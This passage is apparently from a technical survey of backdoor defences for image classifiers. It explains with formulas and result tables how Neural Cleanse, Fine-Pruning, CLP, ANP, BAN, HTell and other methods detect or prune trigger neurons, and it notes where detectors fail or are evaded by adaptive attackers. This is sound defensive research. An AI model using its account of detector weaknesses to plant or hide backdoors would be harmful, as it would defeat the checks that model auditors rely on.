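Later results vary widely, even on the simplest attack. For patch triggers on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 network, Zheng and colleagues found that Fine-Pruning cut attack success to 3 percent, whereas Iwahana and colleagues found that attack success stayed at 100 percent. Clean accuracy fell by 1.7 points in Zheng's tests and by 0.1 in Iwahana's, so the two teams probably changed their networks by very different amounts. Across six attacks, Iwahana and colleagues measured an average remaining success rate of 20 percent on CIFAR-10, 65 percent on GTSRB and 33 percent on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in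 200 classes.

Fine-tuning may also account for some of Fine-Pruning's success. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) varied the share of poisoned training data from 0.1 to 10 percent in *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defences. As the share grew, the attack success left after Fine-Pruning first rose and then dropped sharply. Fine-tuning without pruning gave a similar curve. Their explanation, which doesn't depend on finding the right neurons, is that a heavily poisoned network fits clean data less well, so further training on clean data changes its weights more.

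Fine-Pruning is still a standard baseline. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applies it to models that describe images and answer questions about them. It prunes the largest share of neurons, between 10 and 95 percent, that lowers clean performance by no more than 2.5 percent. A rule like this limits the damage to the model but doesn't depend on how many neurons carry the backdoor.

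### Neurons that fire on a reconstructed trigger

Neural Cleanse, the method that ABS was compared with, reconstructs a trigger for each label and can then use it to rank neurons. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, search for a mask *m* and a pattern Δ that minimise

$$\ell\big(y_t,\, f(x')\big) + \lambda \sum |m|,$$

where $x'$ is the altered image, built from *m* and Δ as in ABS. The first term is large when the network *f* does not assign the altered image to the candidate label $y_t$. The second keeps the mask small. The search adjusts λ as it goes, so that over 99 percent of the clean images still end up with the candidate label. In contrast to the loss in ABS, this one contains a label and no neuron.

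After going through all the labels, the auditor has one mask size per label and looks for an unusually small one. She takes the median size, measures how far each size lies from it, and takes the median of those distances, the MAD. The anomaly index of a label with mask size *s* is

$$\frac{|s - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}.$$

The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation. If seven labels have sizes 40, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110 and 115, the median is 100, the MAD is 10, and the label with size 40 has an index of about 4. Wang and colleagues flag a label if its size is below the median and its index exceeds 2. All six of their backdoored models had an index above 3, and the clean versions were all below 2.

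The auditor can now use the reconstructed trigger the way Gu and colleagues used the real one. She runs clean images through the network with and without the trigger, then ranks the neurons of the second-to-last layer by how much more they fire when it is present.

Wang and colleagues used this kind of ranking to test how many neurons a backdoor needs and how many must be pruned to disable it. The attack still worked when they kept only the top 1 percent of neurons in a layer and set the rest to zero. To bring attack success close to zero on GTSRB, they had to prune about 30 percent of the layer, starting from the top of the ranking, which lowered clean accuracy by 5 points. Two other networks required pruning between 10 and 30 percent.

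They attribute the gap to redundancy: when the strongest neurons are gone, weaker ones can still set off the backdoor. The same thing happens on a smaller scale in the made-up network with two copies of neuron C. But neither figure measures how many neurons are compromised. Setting 99 percent of a layer to zero also removes the activations that support the correct label, so little is left to counteract the trigger neurons. The 30 percent includes every neuron that reacts to the trigger without influencing the answer, like B in the made-up network, so a better order might have stopped the attack with far fewer removals.

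How well pruning works depends heavily on the layer. In one face recogniser, the second-to-last layer had only 160 neurons, and pruning it until attack success fell to 1.6 percent cut clean accuracy from 97.6 to 81.4 percent. Pruning at most 8 percent of the neurons in the last convolutional layer instead brought attack success below 1 percent in all four networks the team had poisoned themselves, and accuracy fell by less than 0.8 points.

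All of this depends on how closely the activations produced by the reconstructed trigger match those produced by the real one. The match was poor in two face-recognition models from an earlier attack, where the real trigger drove the top-ranked neurons to about twice the activation that the reconstructed one did. After 30 percent of the neurons in one of these models were pruned, the reconstructed trigger worked on only 10 percent of images, but the real one still worked on 87 percent. An auditor who tested the repair with the reconstructed trigger would have thought it had nearly succeeded. Retraining the model to give the correct label despite the reconstructed trigger worked much better, reducing the real trigger's success rate to 4 percent.

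Neural Cleanse assumes that one small pattern sends every image to one label, and that few labels have such a pattern. The limit on trigger size varies, and can be well above the 6 percent of the image that the ABS comparison suggests. Wang and colleagues detected white squares covering up to about 19 percent of the image on GTSRB and up to 39 percent in a face recogniser with 1,283 labels. When there are many labels, sending every image to a label without a backdoor takes a large pattern, so even a fairly large trigger stands out. But the outlier test failed once more than 8 of the 43 GTSRB labels had their own backdoors, because small patterns were no longer unusual.

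Iwahana and colleagues moved the search from the image to the last hidden layer. Let $\hat{x}_i$ be that layer's activations on clean image *i*, and $w_k$ the weights that turn them into the logit for label *k*. They look for the smallest shift $s_k$ that gives every image the label *k*:

$$\min_{s_k} \tfrac{1}{2}\|s_k\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (w_k - w_j)^\top (\hat{x}_i + s_k) \ge 0 \ \text{ for all images } i \text{ and labels } j \neq k.$$

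This problem has a single best solution, so the result does not depend on a random starting point. The shift has one entry per neuron, so its entries can be used to rank the neurons. For the true target label, the shift correlated strongly with the trigger-activated change. To find the target label, the auditor measures how many standard deviations the length of each label's shift lies from the mean length. On CIFAR-10, the target label's shift was at least 2.35 standard deviations below the mean in all six attacks, while the shortest shift in a clean network was 1.48 below. On TinyImageNet, however, a clean network had a label whose shift was 2.45 below. The team set the cut-off at 2 for CIFAR-10 and 3.5 for TinyImageNet, and an auditor without clean models for comparison would not know which to use.

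### Traces in the stored statistics

Zheng and colleagues' method needs no trigger, real or reconstructed, because many image networks store statistics about their training data in batch normalization layers. Batch normalization subtracts a channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation. During training, the network computes both from the current batch of images and keeps running averages, which it uses after training. If some training images contained the trigger, they contributed to these averages.

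The method rests on a model of the pre-activations. On the poisoned training set, a share ρ of which has the trigger, each neuron's pre-activation follows a mixture of two normal distributions,

$$(1-\rho)\,N(\mu, \sigma^2) + \rho\, N(\hat\mu, \hat\sigma^2),$$

with the clean images in the first part and the triggered ones in the second. Only in backdoor neurons do the two means differ much.

The auditor computes the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of each channel on her clean images and reads the stored values $\mu_{BN}$ and $\sigma^2_{BN}$ from the model file. She compares them by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution serves as a description of another. It is zero when they are identical. For two normal distributions it is

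$$D_{KL} = \ln\frac{\sigma_{BN}}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu - \mu_{BN})^2}{2\sigma^2_{BN}} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

The method then prunes every neuron whose divergence exceeds its layer's mean by more than *u* standard deviations, where *u* is 3 for CIFAR-10 and 4 for TinyImageNet.

Take a neuron whose pre-activations have mean 0 and variance 1 on clean images and mean 4 and variance 1 on triggered ones. If 10 percent of the training data has the trigger, the stored mean is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. The stored variance is 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 4² = 2.44, because the distance between the two groups adds to the spread within them. The divergence is

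$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2.44 + \frac{1 + 0.16}{4.88} - \frac{1}{2} \approx 0.446 + 0.238 - 0.5 \approx 0.18.$$

Smaller shares of poisoned data give the following values for the same neuron.

| Share of training data with the trigger | Stored mean | Stored variance | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 1.16 | 0.006 |
| 0.1% | 0.004 | 1.016 | 0.00007 |

The neuron reacts to the trigger equally strongly in all three rows, but the divergence shrinks as the share of poisoned data falls. When that share is small, cutting it to a tenth reduces the divergence to roughly a hundredth.

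Whether 0.006 is enough depends on the noise. Even an ordinary neuron scores above zero, because the auditor estimates its mean and variance from a limited sample. With *n* independent values, its divergence has a mean and standard deviation of about 1/*n* each, so a cut-off three standard deviations above the mean is about 4/*n*, or 0.008 for 500 values. The compromised neuron is clearly above this cut-off at 10 percent poisoning but below it at 1 percent. The auditor needs more clean data to detect it at 1 percent, and tens of thousands of values at 0.1 percent.

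Convolutional layers can make a backdoor easier or harder to detect this way. Each image supplies a value at every position in the channel, which presumably explains why Zheng and colleagues could remove three kinds of backdoor with only ten clean images. But a small patch may shift the channel's values at only a few positions. If it affects a tenth of them, a dataset with 10 percent poisoned images shows about as faint a trace as one with 1 percent would if the patch affected every position.

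The main experiments all used a poisoning rate of 10 percent. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the method reduced attack success from 94–100 percent to at most 7 percent, and clean accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. It took 0.39 seconds, compared with 14.6 for Fine-Pruning. On TinyImageNet it reduced six of seven attacks to below 2 percent, but a trigger made to look like a reflection still worked on 24 percent of images. These results are excellent for conspicuous poisoning but provide little evidence about rare triggers, which other pruning methods also have trouble with. At a poisoning rate of 0.05 percent, *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2023) reports that its own method cut clean accuracy to 56 percent and a competing one cut it to 14 percent. The suggested reason is that backdoor neurons are harder to distinguish from the others at such a low rate.

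The cut-off assumes that compromised neurons are rare within their layer. If a fraction *f* of a layer's neurons share the same high divergence and the rest score zero, each high-scoring neuron lies $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$ standard deviations above the mean, which is more than 3 only if *f* is below one tenth. A backdoor spread evenly over a fifth of the layer would therefore raise the mean and standard deviation so much that no neuron exceeded the cut-off. Because the cut-off is relative, a clean network will also often have a few neurons above it, so finding neurons to prune is not evidence of a backdoor.

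The auditor also needs clean images that resemble the training data, or every neuron will seem to diverge. She should run the test before any fine-tuning, which overwrites the stored averages. The test also requires batch normalization, which nearly all language models lack.

### Entropy, for auditors who have the training data

Sometimes the suspicious object is a dataset. A company that has collected images from the web can train a network on them and look at the mixture directly. For this case Zheng and colleagues use differential entropy, which for a quantity with density *p* is

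$$h = -\int p(z)\,\ln p(z)\,dz.$$

The normal distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same variance. The auditor rescales each neuron's pre-activations to mean 0 and variance 1, so a neuron with normally distributed pre-activations has an entropy of about 1.42. A neuron whose pre-activations form two separate groups has lower entropy. The auditor prunes neurons whose entropy is more than *u* standard deviations below their layer's mean.

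The example neuron's entropy is about 1.26 at 10 percent poisoning and about 1.39 at 1 percent. The gap to 1.42 shrinks by a factor of six, while the divergence shrinks by a factor of about thirty, so entropy loses less of its signal when triggers are rare. The auditor can also estimate entropy from the whole training set. In the experiments, the two methods performed about equally well.

Entropy depends only on the shape of the distribution, though, and a clean neuron's pre-activations can also form two groups. For example, if one image in ten shows a ship, a neuron that recognises ships and has a pre-activation averaging 4 on ships and 0 on everything else also has an entropy of 1.26. Zheng and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that clean pre-activations form a single normal distribution. The batch-normalization test relies less on that assumption, because ships contribute to both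 the stored averages and the averages from the auditor's clean sample, so the two match.

### Neurons that are almost always active

Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Training with More Confidence*, propose a criterion that is nearly the opposite of Fine-Pruning's. They flag a neuron if its pre-activation $z_n$ is positive on almost all of the training data:

$$P(z_n \ge 0) \ge 0.95.$$

A patch trigger overwrites certain pixels with fixed values, so all triggered images lie in one flat slice of image space, and the network has to assign the target label to the entire slice. A network can form flat boundaries most easily where its layers act linearly, and a ReLU neuron is linear if its input is always positive. According to this argument, backdoors should therefore push neurons' inputs into the positive range.

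The geometric argument holds for triggers that overwrite pixels, but its extension to individual neurons rests on an observation. In a network with the backdoor confined to known neurons, Wang, Zhai and colleagues found that those neurons had mostly positive pre-activations when the trigger was present, but not on clean images or in a clean network. However, the criterion is computed over all the training images, most of which are clean. The neuron in the running example is positive on half of the clean images and nearly all the triggered ones, so at 10 percent poisoning it is positive on about 55 percent of the training set. It would not be flagged, and a neuron that is positive only when the trigger is present would score even lower.

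The method resets the 3 percent of neurons in each layer whose activations are most often positive, giving them new random weights. It also uses these neurons to identify suspicious training images, deletes those images and continues training. Average attack success fell from 93 to 2 percent, and it stayed below 3 percent even when only 0.5 percent of the data was poisoned. The method failed against triggers that covered 39 percent of the image.

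The defence works well, but its success is weak evidence for the criterion. In the CIFAR-10 tests, at least 98 percent of the images it deleted were poisoned, and it found at least 98 percent of the poisoned images. A network that continues training on nearly clean data may well lose its backdoor regardless of which neurons were reset. The method also worked against triggers that filter or warp the image, which the geometric argument doesn't cover because they don't overwrite pixels with fixed values.

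### Choosing a method

An auditor's choice depends first on what she has and then on which assumption she is willing to make.

| Situation | Method | What it assumes about the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| A finished model with batch normalization and a few clean images | Divergence from the stored statistics | Triggered images were common in training and shifted a few neurons per layer |
| A finished model, clean images and time to search every label | Neural Cleanse | A small pattern sends all images to one label, and its reconstruction excites the same neurons |
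| A finished model and enough clean data to retrain it | Fine-Pruning | The backdoor uses neurons that clean inputs leave idle |
| A suspicious dataset | Entropy | Triggered images form a separate group in a few neurons, and clean images do not |
| A suspicious dataset and control of the training | The almost-always-active criterion | The backdoor makes neurons behave linearly |

For a finished image classifier, the divergence test is the sensible first check because it takes under a second. It may miss a backdoor if triggers were rare in training. Neural Cleanse depends less directly on the poisoning rate, and it gives the auditor a trigger she can use to test suspect neurons causally. Fine-Pruning suits someone who wants a safer model and does not care which neurons were responsible. An auditor without clean data has to rank neurons by their weights instead.

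Abbasi and colleagues recommend inspecting activations mainly to decide which models to examine more closely and where to prune. They warn that triggers that vary from image to image, or whose influence is spread widely, may leave no strong signature. Researchers can measure how many of the pruned neurons carried the backdoor only in networks where someone planted it in known neurons.

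## Ranking neurons by their weights and their sensitivity

A trigger is usually a small change to the input that has a large effect on the network's answer, so it makes sense to look for neurons that react strongly to small changes. An auditor can estimate this sensitivity from the weights alone, or change the weights slightly and see how this affects the network's answers on clean images.

### How far a small change can move a channel

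Zheng and colleagues took the first route with Channel Lipschitzness Pruning (CLP), which needs no images at all. The name comes from the Lipschitz constant of a function *g*, the smallest number *L* for which

$$\|g(x) - g(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x - x'\|_2$$

holds for every pair of inputs. If *L* is 5, moving the input by a distance of 1 moves the output by at most 5.

CLP treats everything between the image and one channel as a single function of this kind. Its exact constant is hard to compute in a deep network, so the method uses an upper bound. A layer with weight matrix *W* can stretch a change by at most a factor σ(*W*), its spectral norm, and ReLU never stretches anything. For channel *k* of layer *l*, whose own weights are $w_k^{(l)}$, the factors multiply to

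$$\|F_k^{(l)}\|_{\text{Lip}} \le \|w_k^{(l)}\|_2 \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} \sigma(W^{(i)}).$$

All the channels in a layer share the product over the earlier layers, so the auditor needs only the factor from each channel's own weights to compare them.

In a convolutional layer, those weights form a kernel, with one small grid of numbers for each channel of the previous layer. CLP arranges the kernel as a matrix $M_k$ with one row per grid and takes its spectral norm. This approximates the norm of the full convolution, which would take much more time and memory to compute.

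Batch normalization then divides the channel's output by the stored standard deviation and multiplies it by a learned scale $\gamma_k$. CLP merges this step with the convolution into one linear layer. With stored variance $v_k$ and a tiny constant η that prevents division by zero, the channel's score is

$$s_k = \frac{|\gamma_k|}{\sqrt{v_k + \eta}}\;\sigma(M_k).$$

The rescaling can reverse a ranking. Take two channels with a learned scale of 1. One has a kernel norm of 0.5 and a stored standard deviation of 0.1, so it scores 5. The other has a kernel norm of 2 and a stored standard deviation of 2, so it scores 1, although its kernel norm is four times as large.

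CLP prunes a channel if its score is more than *u* standard deviations above the mean of its layer:

$$s_k > \mu + u\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}(s_j-\mu)^2},$$

where *K* is the number of channels in the layer and μ is their mean score. Zheng and colleagues set *u* to 3 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on TinyImageNet.

In a ResNet-18 with a patch backdoor, the bound correlated strongly with the trigger-activated change, and most of the channels that the trigger moved furthest had abnormally high bounds. This supports using CLP as a stand-in for the second definition of a compromised neuron, but the evidence comes from only one network. Pruning provides causal evidence. Lowering *u* cut attack success to nearly zero well before it reduced clean accuracy, so the top-scoring channels must have included some that the backdoor depended on and few that were needed to classify ordinary images. With *u* fixed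 at 3, CLP reduced the average success rate of seven attacks on CIFAR-10 from 99 percent to 3 percent and lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points. The method took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor.

The share of poisoned training data made little difference. With 1, 5 or 10 percent of the data poisoned, none of the five attacks tested kept a success rate much above 10 percent. This is an advantage over comparing a network's stored statistics with clean data, a test whose signal fades quickly when triggered images were rare in training.

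The score's main weakness is that it describes the worst case. A neuron with weights (3, 4) has a norm of 5, and it moves by 5 if its inputs change by (0.6, 0.8), but it does not move at all if they change by the same amount in the direction (0.8, −0.6). Because the score does not account for which changes a trigger can produce, CLP can flag a channel that responds strongly to an ordinary feature and miss one with modest weights whose inputs the trigger shifts a long way. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a detector described below, adds that estimates of Lipschitz constants are usually too high and that the CLP paper says little about how a channel's constant relates to that of the whole network.

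Choosing *u* is also difficult. Zheng and colleagues generally recommend 3 to 4, but the best value for VGG-16, a common architecture, was about 9, which did not work for the other architectures. An auditor with no data can't check the result, because she can't measure attack success or clean accuracy after pruning.

### Why the outlier rule cannot flag a tenth of a layer

CLP's cut-off has the same form as the one for stored batch-normalization statistics, so it too fails when too many channels in a layer are raised. The limit does not depend on what the scores measure. Suppose that a share *p* of a layer's channels has the score *a* + *d* and all the others have the score *a*. The mean is then *a* + *pd*. A raised channel lies (1 − *p*)*d* above the mean and an ordinary one lies *pd* below it, so the variance is

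$$p(1-p)^2d^2 + (1-p)p^2d^2 = p(1-p)\,d^2.$$

Dividing a raised channel's distance from the mean by the standard deviation gives

$$\frac{(1-p)\,d}{d\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

The size of the increase, *d*, cancels out, so however sensitive the raised channels are, they exceed the cut-off only if *p* is below 1/(1 + *u*²), which is one tenth for *u* = 3.

| *u* | The share of raised channels must be below | Most the rule can flag in a layer of 64 | Most the rule can flag in a layer of 512 |
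|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 6 | 51 |
| 4 | 5.9% | 3 | 30 |
| 5 | 3.8% | 2 | 19 |
| 9 | 1.2% | 0 | 6 |

The rule fails abruptly as more channels are raised. In a layer of 64 channels, if six are raised equally, they lie 3.11 standard deviations above the mean and the rule flags all of them, but if seven are raised, they lie 2.85 above it and the rule flags none.

This ceiling holds even when the scores are unequal. By Cantelli's inequality, at most a share 1/(1 + *u*²) of any set of numbers can lie *u* or more standard deviations above the mean. With *u* = 3, CLP can never prune more than a tenth of a layer.

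In practice the rule often fails sooner, because ordinary channels differ among themselves. If their scores have a standard deviation of *s*, a typical raised channel lies

$$\frac{(1-p)\,d}{\sqrt{s^2 + p(1-p)\,d^2}}$$

standard deviations above the layer's mean. For channels raised by 4*s*, this is 3.7 when they make up 1 percent of the layer but only 2.9 when they make up 5 percent.

One extreme channel can also raise the cut-off so much that the rule misses other high-scoring channels. Suppose that in a layer of 64, one channel scores 10, five score 3 and the others score 0. With *u* = 3, the cut-off is 4.75, so the rule catches only the first. If that channel scored 0 instead, the cut-off would be 2.65 and the rule would catch the other five. The auditor could run the rule again after each round of pruning, but every round may also remove ordinary channels. If the scores in each layer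 followed a normal distribution, about six of the roughly 4,800 channels in a ResNet-18 would exceed the cut-off even in a clean network. A rule based on medians, like the one Neural Cleanse applies to trigger sizes, would tolerate a larger share of high-scoring channels.

Under this ceiling, CLP removed the CIFAR-10 backdoors while pruning less than a tenth of any layer, so those backdoors must have depended on a fairly small set of channels, as the field commonly assumes.

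### Perturbing neurons on clean images

CLP estimates how much a neuron's output changes when the image changes. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) measure the effect of altering a neuron on the network's answers. Their method, ANP, needs a few clean images.

ANP multiplies each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its constant by 1 + ξ, so that the neuron's output becomes

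$$h = \phi\big((1+\delta)\,w^\top h_{\text{prev}} + (1+\xi)\,b\big),$$

where $h_{\text{prev}}$ holds the outputs of the previous layer. Both δ and ξ must stay between −ε and ε, the perturbation budget. An optimizer then looks for the values, across all *n* neurons at once, that do the most damage to accuracy on the clean images:

$$\max_{\delta,\,\xi\,\in\,[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^n} L\big((1+\delta)\odot w,\;(1+\xi)\odot b\big).$$

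Here *L* is the average loss, and ⊙ multiplies all of a neuron's weights by that neuron's own factor.

Wu and Wang tried this on one clean ResNet-18 and two backdoored ones, with class 0 as the target label. At every perturbation budget, the backdoored networks made more errors than the clean one. Most of their errors were clean images classified as class 0, because the perturbation had activated the backdoor without a trigger. The clean network misclassified images as other classes, such as class 3.

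For example, suppose a backdoor neuron has a weighted input of 0.5 on a clean image and a constant of −0.6. The sum is −0.1, so ReLU sets the output to zero. With a budget of 0.4, the optimizer can raise the weighted input to 0.7 and weaken the constant to −0.36. The neuron now outputs 0.34, although the image has not changed.

ABS also drives neurons to unusual values, but one at a time. ANP perturbs all neurons together, so it can in principle set off a backdoor that no single neuron could trigger, such as the one in the made-up sign reader whose influence is split between two neurons. But the worst perturbation may push many neurons to the limit of the budget, so the size of each neuron's perturbation is not a useful way to rank them.

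ANP gets its ranking from a mask *m*, with one number between 0 and 1 for each neuron. A value of 1 leaves the neuron's weights as they are and a value of 0 removes them. The method looks for the mask that solves

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\,L(m\odot w,\,b) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\,\xi\,\in\,[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^n} L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\;(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big].$$

The term with weight α keeps the masked network accurate on clean images. The other term penalises masks that leave the network easy to disrupt. In the example, lowering the neuron's mask to 0 reduces its largest possible weighted input from 0.7 to 0.2. Adding the constant of −0.36 makes the total negative, so the perturbation can no longer activate the neuron.

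The algorithm starts with every mask value at 1. In each round, it draws random perturbations, moves them one step in the direction that raises the loss, and then adjusts the mask to lower the objective. After 2,000 rounds, it prunes every neuron with a mask value below 0.2. In networks with batch normalization, it perturbs and masks the learned scale and shift instead of the weights and the constant, because normalization would cancel a common factor applied to both.

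With 500 clean images, α = 0.2 and ε = 0.4, ANP cut five of six attacks on CIFAR-10 to below 1 percent and the sixth to 4 percent. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points on average. But the outcome depends on how hard the algorithm searches for a damaging perturbation. These are results for a trigger blended into the whole image, which worked on 100 percent of images before pruning:

| Budget ε | Perturbation steps per round | Neurons pruned | Attack success left | Clean accuracy |
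|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 159 | 65.2% | 93.6% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 259 | 0.9% | 92.7% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 233 | 0.5% | 93.4% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 296 | 31.3% | 94.3% |

A weak search misses backdoor neurons, but a very strong one makes so many neurons look sensitive that ANP can't separate the backdoor neurons from the rest. This is why pruning 296 neurons worked worse than pruning 233. An auditor who chose her settings by clean accuracy, the only measure she can see, would pick the last row. Wu and Wang suggest that she tune the method on a backdoor she plants herself, since the best settings were similar across attacks.

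Other teams got mixed results when they tested ANP against blended triggers. Zheng and colleagues found that it reduced attack success to 5 percent, but Xu and colleagues, using the original paper's default settings, found that attack success was still 97 percent.

ANP finds compromised neurons more precisely than Fine-Pruning. ANP pruned about 5 percent of the ResNet-18, whereas Fine-Pruning removed most of a layer. In a small network for handwritten digits, removing two neurons from the second convolutional layer cut attack success to 0.4 percent and left clean accuracy at 99 percent. Removing 150 neurons from the fully connected layer of the same network left attack success at 4.4 percent and reduced accuracy to 92 percent.

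ANP also prunes some neurons that aren't part of the backdoor. Clean networks contain sensitive neurons too, and Wu and Wang suspect that some of these receive low mask values late in the search. When they learned a mask without any perturbation, pruning by it also stopped the attack after removing about 5 percent of neurons, but clean accuracy soon began to fall. The perturbation seems to help mainly by making ANP prune fewer ordinary neurons.

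### Turning sensitivity into a verdict

ANP assumes that a network has a backdoor and repairs it. BAN ("backdoors activated by adversarial neuron noise") uses the same kind of perturbation to decide whether a network has a backdoor. If noise in the neurons makes the network assign clean images from every class to a single class, that class is probably the target label.

The noise alone gave Xu and colleagues unstable results, which they put down to its random starting point. They therefore added a mask on the features, meaning the activations of the last hidden layer. Let *g*(*x*) be the features of image *x*, *h* the final layer that turns them into logits, and ℓ the loss. The mask *m* minimises

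$$\ell\big(h(g(x)\odot m),\,y\big) - \ell\big(h(g(x)\odot(1-m)),\,y\big) + \lambda\,|m|.$$

The features that *m* keeps should lead to the correct label *y*, and the features it leaves out should lead away from *y*. The last term keeps the mask small. BAN then runs clean images through the noisy network using only the features that the mask left out. In this test, one small network with a patch backdoor assigned the target label to 3,607 of 5,000 images. The clean version of the network assigned it to 419, compared with 500 for an even split over ten classes.

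The main experiment covered three architectures trained on CIFAR-10, with 20 models for each combination of architecture and attack. Each cell below gives the number of models flagged out of 60.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | Unicorn | BTI-DBF, improved | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean models) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| Patch | 56 | 46 | 49 | 53 | 59 |
| Blended noise | 59 | 48 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
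| Warped image | 34 | 47 | 55 | 48 | 59 |
| Different pattern for each image | 0 | 37 | 44 | 54 | 59 |
| Reduced colour depth | 9 | 33 | 40 | 50 | 58 |

BAN classified 97.2 percent of all the models correctly, compared with 86.4 percent for the improved BTI-DBF and 60.6 percent for Neural Cleanse. It also correctly classified all 60 larger-scale models trained on TinyImageNet and on 200 classes of ImageNet, 40 of which were backdoored. On CIFAR-10, BAN took 56 seconds per ResNet-18, while BTI-DBF took 77. With 200 ImageNet classes, BAN took about 19 minutes and BTI-DBF took 97.

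BAN needs a set of clean images (1 percent of the size of the training set in these tests) and a careful choice of λ. Raising λ from 0.7 to 0.8 in one network reduced the total size of the mask from 7,898 to 597, out of a possible 8,192. The tests used a λ of 0.75.

The verdict includes a target label but doesn't identify the neurons that carry the backdoor. Xu and colleagues' repair doesn't identify them either, because it trains the whole network further on clean images to give the right answer both with and without the noise. This cut average attack success from 99 to 2 percent, compared with 39 percent after ordinary fine-tuning.

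### Why newer detectors missed simple triggers

FeatureRE, Unicorn and BTI-DBF are newer than Neural Cleanse and look for a trigger's effects inside the network as well as in the pixels. This helps with triggers that warp an image or differ from one image to the next. But in the table, all three found fewer patch and blended-noise backdoors than Neural Cleanse. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the methods' reliance on prominent backdoor features, which are easy to separate from those of ordinary images.

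The original version of BTI-DBF uses a feature mask like BAN's but without the penalty on mask size. On ResNet-18, it found 39 of 40 backdoors that used image-specific patterns or reduced colour depth, but only 5 of 20 patch backdoors and none of 20 blended ones.

Without the penalty, the mask for a patch backdoor grew to 8,054 out of 8,192 and left out almost no features. Those few features gave a loss of 2.17, close to the ln 10, or about 2.30, of a network that gives ten classes equal probability. They may therefore have contained too little information, rather than leading to wrong answers. Once the team added the penalty, the mask shrank to 2,259, and the features it left out still led to the correct label, with a loss of 0.26, so there was no conspicuous group of backdoor features to find. For the colour-depth trigger, the features left out had a loss of 2.80, worse than giving every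 class equal probability, so they did point to a wrong label.

A backdoor also becomes more prominent as the attacker poisons more of the training data. For the patch trigger, the loss on the features left out was 0.17 with 1 percent of the data poisoned, 0.35 with 5 percent and 2.06 with 10 percent. The main tests used 5 percent. Many papers use 10 percent, and at that rate the older detectors might have found the same patch much more easily.

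### Detectors that examine only the prediction head

Two detectors from 2026 look almost exclusively at the prediction head, the last part of a classifier, which turns the final features into one logit per label. Triggers vary, but each has to give the target label the highest logit.

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, introduce HTell, which feeds random vectors into the head in place of real features. Their argument is that a backdoor tends to enlarge the region of feature space that belongs to the target label, so that random vectors land there unusually often. For *N* random vectors, HTell usually computes each label's average probability,

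$$r_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_{n,i},$$

and flags the model if the largest average exceeds a threshold. In one test with ten labels the threshold was 0.179, where an even split would give each label 0.1. The vectors have to suit the architecture. Uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 work for networks whose final features are never negative, while normally distributed ones work better for most others.

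HTell detected 99.0 percent of 4,850 backdoored image classifiers and wrongly flagged 2.1 percent of 426 clean ones, taking 12.7 milliseconds per model. On a smaller set of models used to compare it with other detectors, Neural Cleanse detected 47 percent of the backdoored models. BARBIE, a recent detector, detected 88 percent but also flagged 59 percent of the clean models, and it took an average of 1.7 hours per model. HTell was more than 30,000 times as fast as MM-BD, the fastest gradient-based detector in the comparison.

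DFBScanner, from an overlapping team, looks for backdoors without running the network (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*). For each label, it computes up to 62 statistics from the final layer's weights and constants, such as the mean weight, the length of the weight vector and how far each of these is from the other labels' values. It averages the chosen statistics into one score per label and compares the profile of scores with that of clean models. If the two differ too much, it flags the model and marks the label with the highest score as the suspected target.

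Several statistics are necessary because backdoors change the final layer in different ways, increasing the target label's weights in some networks and its bias term in others. An earlier detector that used only the mean weight caught 64 percent of backdoored models on the DFBScanner test set. DFBScanner caught 97.2 percent and flagged 0.95 percent of clean models, taking about a millisecond on an ordinary processor. On the full collection of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, it caught the same share but flagged 4.2 percent of clean models. It was weakest on CIFAR-10, where it caught 80 percent of backdoored VGG-16 models and 66 percent of those with a small six-layer architecture.

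Both methods are "data-free" only in that the auditor needs no images when testing a model. Setting the thresholds and other options required training 85 clean and 485 backdoored models for HTell, and 160 clean and 864 backdoored models for DFBScanner. These calibration models also shared datasets and architectures with the models under test, and the HTell paper acknowledges that new architectures could be difficult. Without trusted models for calibration, HTell could still rank a mixed collection well, with backdoored models mostly at the top.

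Attackers who know about these detectors can evade them. In the most successful attacks tested, HTell's detection rate fell to 5 percent and DFBScanner's fell to 2.5 percent.

The speed makes it feasible to screen every model uploaded to a public repository, which would be impractical with a method that takes hours. However, the auditor learns only which label is suspicious, not which inner neurons respond to the trigger. When a backdoor has many targets, HTell does not identify the labels either, because its variant for such cases only compares the model's overall profile with that of clean models.

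But when there is a single target, knowing it can save a lot of work. An auditor of a 200-label classifier could reconstruct a trigger for only the flagged label, then use that trigger to test the channels that CLP or ANP ranked highest.

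## Telling a backdoor neuron from a strong ordinary feature

An auditor may have a flagged model, a reconstructed trigger and a short list of suspect neurons even when nobody planted a backdoor. Clean networks also learn some features that strongly favour one class, and pasting such a feature onto other pictures can change the network's prediction.

### Antlers, and two models nobody could explain

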